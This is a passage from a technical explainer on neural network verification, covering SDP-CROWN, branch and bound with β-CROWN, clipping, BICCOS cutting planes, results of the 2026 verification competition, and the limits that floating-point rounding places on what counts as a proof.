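The minimum of −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the unit disc is about −1.41. Bound propagation uses slopes of −1/2 and an offset of −1, which gives a lower bound of −1.71. With the same slopes, the new offset is −0.71 and the bound equals the exact minimum. For n neurons of this kind, the new offset is smaller in magnitude by a factor of √n.

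For a ball with any other centre, SDP-CROWN derives the offset from a semidefinite relaxation that uses a 3 × 3 matrix for each neuron and one constraint on the sum of the lifted squares. The dual of this relaxation has a formula with one free multiplier, which belongs to the constraint that defines the ball. Any positive value of the multiplier gives a valid offset, so the verifier can optimise the multiplier along with the slopes. This adds one parameter per layer, compared with about n² in a full semidefinite program.

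The largest test network classified small colour photographs and had 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. SDP-CROWN proved that 63.5% of the images were correctly classified and robust to changes of Euclidean length up to 8/255, taking 73 seconds per image. α-CROWN proved this for 2.5%, and an attack showed that at most 72.5% could be robust. But the researchers had retrained all their networks to limit the effect of small input changes. On this network, multiplying together the largest stretching factor of each weight matrix was enough to prove robustness for 47.5% of the images in about a second.

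SDP-CROWN also loses some of the strength of the full semidefinite relaxation. The full semidefinite program finished on only one of the networks, a small digit classifier, where it proved 53% of the images robust in 0.3 hours each. On the same network, SDP-CROWN proved 32.5% robust in 2.5 seconds each.

### Keeping the shape of the ball

SDP-CROWN's bounds become loose on ordinary networks because a weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid. The method encloses this tilted ellipsoid in one aligned with the coordinate axes, which can be much too wide in directions where the tilted one is narrow. Affine-image SDP-CROWN (Chiu et al., 2026) also keeps the exact relation z = Wx + b between the layer's input and its pre-activations. It optimises the slopes over the resulting set, whereas the original 2025 SDP-CROWN took its slopes from the rule for boxes.

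Keeping this relation requires a large dense matrix to be positive semidefinite. The method instead requires that, after rescaling, each diagonal entry be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Any symmetric matrix with this property is positive semidefinite, so the bound remains valid, and checking the property only requires adding up entries. The condition suits convolutional layers, where most entries are zero because two pixels interact only if the same filter window covers both.

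Chiu and colleagues tested it on five networks that had not had the special training. The table gives the share of images proved correctly classified and robust. BICCOS is an earlier verifier that combines bound propagation with case splitting and extra linear inequalities.

| Network | Radius | Upper limit from attack | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN (2025) | Affine-image version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
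| Digits, ordinary training | 0.15 | 98% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% |
| Photographs, ordinary training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training, first network | 32/255 | 63.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training, second network | 32/255 | 53% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% |

The new method improves on the best earlier one by 17 to 57.5 percentage points. It took 4 to 25 seconds per image, compared with 7 to 8 for the 2025 version. Multiplying the stretching factors of the weight matrices proved no images robust on any of these networks, so the improvement here does not depend on special training.

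On the running example, affine-image SDP-CROWN still gives only −1/4. It uses the exact relation z₂ = −z₁, but its relaxation allows the lifted variable for x² to be 1 when x is 0, and does not require m₁m₂ and p₁p₂ to be non-negative.

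## Branch and bound: splitting until the relaxation is exact

A relaxation can leave a true property undecided however long the solver runs. On the running example, the triangle program gives a bound of −1/4. A verifier can tighten this bound by splitting the problem into cases, such as x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. The network is affine in each case, so the bound becomes exactly 1/4. *Branch and bound* makes these splits automatically, and only where the bounds are too weak without them.

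### The procedure and why it ends

The verifier first computes a lower bound for the whole problem and searches for a counterexample. If the bound is not positive and the search finds nothing, it proceeds as follows:

1. Pick an undecided problem and one of its unstable neurons.
2. Make two subproblems. One adds the constraints z ≥ 0 and a = z, the other z ≤ 0 and a = 0.
3. Compute a lower bound for each. Discard a subproblem if its bound is positive or if no input satisfies its constraints.
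4. Repeat until nothing is left, which proves the property, or until some input violates it.

Every allowed input belongs to at least one of the two subproblems created by a split, so splitting excludes no allowed inputs. The smallest lower bound over all the subproblems is therefore a valid lower bound for the original problem at every stage, and a verifier that runs out of time can still report it.

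For a ReLU network, the procedure must end. If k neurons are unstable at the start, no chain of splits is longer than k, because each split makes one of them stable for good. At the end of a full chain no neuron is unstable, so a single linear program gives the exact minimum for that case or shows that the case is empty. If the minimum is zero or less, the solution contains a real counterexample. There are at most 2ᵏ of these cases, and since exact verification is NP-hard, no branching rule is likely to avoid exponential growth on every network.

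The argument holds only if the bounding method enforces the split constraints. A method that ignores them may report a negative value at an input that belongs to a different case. If this happens after all the splits have been made, the verifier cannot resolve it by splitting further.

### One split on the running example

Even with two neurons, it matters which one the verifier splits. The whole gap in the running example comes from a₂, so splitting the second neuron proves the property even if the first stays relaxed. In one case a₂ = −x and the margin is a₁ + 1/4, which is at least 1/4. In the other case a₂ = 0 and the margin is a₁ − x + 1/4, which is also at least 1/4 because a₁ ≥ x.

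Suppose instead that the verifier splits the first neuron but keeps the old pre-activation bounds of −1 and 1 for the second. When x ≥ 0, the margin is 1/4 − a₂, and a₂ can still be as large as (1 − x)/2 under the triangle relaxation. The lower bound is −1/4, at x = 0, the same as before the split. The other case also gives −1/4. The split helps only if the verifier also recomputes the second neuron's bounds. Since −x is never positive when x ≥ 0, that neuron is off and the margin is 1/4.

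Real verifiers face both decisions thousands of times: which neuron to split, and how many bounds to recompute afterwards.

### Splitting the input set instead

A verifier can also cut the input box in two along one input. Neither part is ever empty, and the smaller box tightens the pre-activation bounds in every layer. The cut doesn't have to fall exactly on a bend. If the verifier cuts the running example at x = 0.1, the second neuron is still unstable on [−1, 0.1], but its triangle is only about 0.09 high at the bend. The lower bound is about 0.16, which is enough.

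Halving every side of a box with n inputs gives 2ⁿ boxes, which is manageable for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but not for the thousands in an image. The number of cuts also depends on how close the minimum margin is to zero, and if it is exactly zero, the procedure may never finish.

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that splitting neurons is better than splitting inputs for convolutional networks with around a thousand neurons. Some current tools use both. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

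### Earlier verifiers as special cases

Bunel and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that several existing verifiers from different research communities were all forms of branch and bound. The extended account, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019), describes a verifier by three choices: which subproblem to examine next, how to split it, and how to compute bounds.

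Reluplex finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, then repairs the violated ReLU constraints one at a time. It splits a ReLU that needs repairing too often. Its relaxation uses the box's upper bound, a ≤ u, instead of the triangle's upper bound. Ehlers's verifier, Planet, uses the full triangle but has no rule for choosing which neuron to split.

Their toy network shows what the bounding choice is worth. Its output is −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −2 and 2, and the property is that the output stays above −5. With the box's upper sides both neurons can output 4 at once, so the bound is −8 and Reluplex has to keep working. The triangles give −4, which is exact, and no split is necessary. (The paper gives this bound as −3, which cannot be right, since the input (2, 2) produces −4.)

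To choose which neuron to split, Bunel and colleagues use the backward pass of Wong and Kolter to estimate how much each split would raise the bound. This estimate is fast but rough. De Palma and colleagues also start with a quick score, but then compute actual bounds for the most promising candidates before choosing one.

### A multiplier for every split

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved a linear program for every subproblem. Bound propagation is much faster, but its last step minimises a linear function over the whole input set and so ignores the split constraints. *Beta-CROWN* fixes this with a Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. It subtracts βz from the objective if the split is z ≥ 0, and adds βz if the split is z ≤ 0. Each multiplier changes only one coefficient in the backward pass. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound by weak duality, so the verifier can adjust the multipliers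 together with the slopes of α-CROWN and stop at any point.

Take the running example after the unhelpful split, in the case x ≥ 0 with old bounds for the second neuron. Bound propagation arrives at the function x/2 − 1/4 and minimises it over [−1, 1], which gives −3/4. With the multiplier the function is

```
(1/2 − β)·x − 1/4
```

and β = 1/2 raises the bound to −1/4. This is the value that the linear program gave, and the paper proves that the two always agree if the slopes and multipliers are optimal and the pre-activation bounds are fixed.

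The multipliers can also tighten the pre-activation bounds. In this case, the maximum of −x + βx over [−1, 1] is an upper bound on z₂ = −x. With β = 1 this bound is zero, so the second neuron is off and the margin is exactly 1/4.

The verifier can detect empty cases in the same way. Suppose two neurons have pre-activations x and x − 1/2, and the splits require x ≤ 0 and x − 1/2 ≥ 0. With the same multiplier β on both, the added terms are βx − β(x − 1/2) = β/2. The bound grows without limit as β grows, which shows that no input satisfies both constraints. Plain CROWN cannot detect empty cases, so branch and bound with CROWN also needs a linear-programming solver to be complete.

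Because every subproblem uses the same matrix operations, a GPU can bound many of them at once. The table gives averages over 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a time limit of one hour per property.

| Source of the bounds | Time | Subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming solver | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Bound propagation without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
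| Lagrangian decomposition, De Palma and colleagues | 309 s | 38,239 | 7% |
| β-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

β-CROWN got through about 1,800 subproblems per second, compared with one every two seconds or so for the linear-programming solver. Some of the difference is hardware, since the solver ran on a CPU and most of the competing figures come from their authors' own reports.

Splitting a problem into many cases with a weak relaxation can also verify more images in less time than solving it once with a strong relaxation. On an adversarially trained digit classifier, a semidefinite verifier from 2020 proved 43.4% of 200 images robust and took more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN, which splits and uses a weaker relaxation, proved 70.5% robust in an average of 21 seconds per image. An attack showed that at most 76.5% could be robust.

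### Clipping the input box

β-CROWN can in principle recompute the pre-activation bounds in every subproblem, but this takes too long because hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, existing implementations therefore compute these bounds once at the start and keep them, so they are in the same position as the running example after the unhelpful split.

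Clipping recovers much of the loss with little extra computation. Bound propagation has already produced a lower bound on each hidden neuron's pre-activation that is linear in the input. If a split requires the pre-activation to be at most zero, this lower bound must also be at most zero, which gives a linear constraint on the input. A counterexample must have a margin of zero or less, which gives another linear constraint in the same way.

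The simpler version, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every point of the original satisfying a constraint. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1 and a split implies x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1. Since each input is at least −1, the other can be at most 0. The verifier then evaluates its stored linear bounds on the smaller box. For a neuron with pre-activation x₁ + x₂ + 1/2, the upper bound falls from 2.5 to 0.5, so the neuron is still unstable.

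Complete clipping uses the constraint itself rather than the smaller box. Here it gives an upper bound of −0.5, so the neuron is off. Each neuron needs its own optimisation, but with one constraint the dual has a single multiplier, and its best value is at one of at most n breakpoints for n inputs. Sorting the breakpoints is enough to find it. With several constraints, the method improves one multiplier at a time.

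In one example with three hidden layers of up to 4,096 neurons, fully recomputing the bounds took 10 seconds per subproblem, while evaluating the stored bounds on a clipped box took 0.3 seconds. Clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96% on some benchmarks.

### Learning from finished branches

A *cutting plane*, or cut, is a linear inequality added to a relaxation to remove part of it without removing any solution that matters. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, the first bound propagation method that can use arbitrary cuts. Each cut gets its own multiplier, as a split does in β-CROWN. The cuts come from an integer-programming solver, which works well on small networks but may not produce any cuts for a large one before time runs out.

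BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, takes its cuts from the search itself. Suppose that the verifier has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on. With δ = 1 for "on" and δ = 0 for "off", this means

```
δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1
```

and the verifier can add the inequality to every other subproblem, including those that have split neither neuron. (The cut does remove real inputs, but only ones with a positive margin. It can change the minimum of the remaining problem but cannot hide a counterexample.)

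Shorter cuts exclude more points. In the running example, suppose the verifier has proved the case in which both neurons are on, which contains only x = 0. The resulting cut is δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1. It doesn't help, because the relaxation's false solution can satisfy it with δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = 1/2. If the verifier drops the condition on the first neuron, the bound is still positive, so the cut can be shortened to δ₂ ≤ 0. The second neuron must then be off, and the relaxation gives 1/4. BICCOS scores the neurons on each finished branch to decide which conditions to try dropping. It also grows many shallow search trees before the main search, only to collect cuts.

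### Smooth activations and comparisons between runs

The natural place to split a ReLU is zero, where it bends. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* allows other branching points and also handles operations with several inputs, such as products. A smooth function never becomes exactly linear after a split, so the 2ᵏ argument no longer applies. The relaxation still improves quickly, because halving a short interval reduces the largest gap between a smooth curve and its chord to about a quarter of its size.

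Some properties compare two runs of the same network. For example, an adaptive cruise control should not react very differently to similar situations. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* splits on whether a neuron's pre-activation is larger in one run or the other. Of 817 problems, this solved more than splitting each run's neurons separately did. But knowing which pre-activation is larger does not determine whether either neuron is on, so the method is incomplete.

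### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues announced the results of the seventh verification competition in July 2026. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points and the others receive a proportionate share, so a tool can score at most 2,400 points on the main track's 24 benchmarks. The table shows how the four leading tools and a deliberately simple baseline performed on the track's 3,373 problems.

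| Tool | Score | Solved | Proved | Counterexamples | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (baseline) | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

(The last column includes counterexamples that a tool claimed but did not supply.)

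α,β-CROWN combines most of the methods described above. Vibecheck is new, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The organisers conclude, as they did the year before, that the best tools combine bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 problems in a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, but missed first place because of the penalty for its one wrong answer. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the problems in a benchmark of sentence classifiers, but scored nothing because the same penalty applied to its 86 wrong answers.

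Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of what splitting adds. SuperSimple runs an attack and then bound propagation with optimised slopes, but never splits. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139. On a malware classifier the figures were 120 and 121, so splitting was hardly necessary there. The totals somewhat overstate the need for splitting, because the designers of several benchmarks left out properties that plain bound propagation can prove.

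The networks ranged from synthetic test networks with about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network. The largest network had only 18 properties to verify, some allowing a change to a single pixel value and others to all of them. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, but this is far from proving that the classifier is robust in general. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. On two much smaller vision transformers, with changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights and activations are mostly restricted to −1 and 1, though α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45.

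### When the worst case stays away

Most of these results are far better than one would expect from 2ᵏ. A small input set leaves few neurons unstable, and many of those barely affect the margin, so the verifier never has to split them. Training can further reduce the number of unstable neurons. One benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, much as the hardness proofs do, and four tools solved all 100 of its problems. This is consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns how difficulty grows with size, and random formulas of this size are usually easy for modern SAT solvers.

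Chiu and colleagues note that branch and bound, cuts and clipping all usually become less effective at larger perturbation radii, because more neurons become unstable and the relaxations loosen at the same time. A better relaxation still helps at these radii. Adding branch and bound to their affine-image method increased its lead over the best earlier verifiers from 17–57.5 percentage points to 27–63.5.

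Training for verifiability doesn't remove the problem either. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained with current methods for provable robustness. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 properties (4.99%) undecided. The table covers the four CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | Change per pixel | Correct without attack | Proved robust | Undecided |
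|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Because of the undecided cases, the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62% in the first row and from 60.28% to 74.61% in the second, so nobody can tell from these figures which of the two networks is more robust. Far fewer cases are undecided for the networks trained for larger changes, but those networks misclassify more than 40% of the unaltered images.

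### What "proved" means on a computer

Proofs of soundness and completeness usually assume exact real arithmetic, but verifiers compute with rounded numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits. If a calculation involves values near 100, one rounding step can shift the result by several millionths, so a computed lower bound of 0.000001 doesn't prove that the true value is positive. A verifier can account for this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step, but this takes extra time. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU.

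Counterexamples have the same difficulty. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the input constraints by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for an input just outside the allowed set. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed reference software. If the output falls short of violating the property by at most 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but tools that proved the property lose none. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so the verdict on a very close case depends on the software.

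A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample. When the right answer is not known in advance, a false proof can be detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox received credit for 204 proofs, although it only samples and optimises, and its developer describes these results as unsound. ACT reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, so ACT received credit for all 200, but this does not establish that the proofs are correct. The organisers eventually want to require tools to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds, and researchers are already working on verifiers that generate such proofs.
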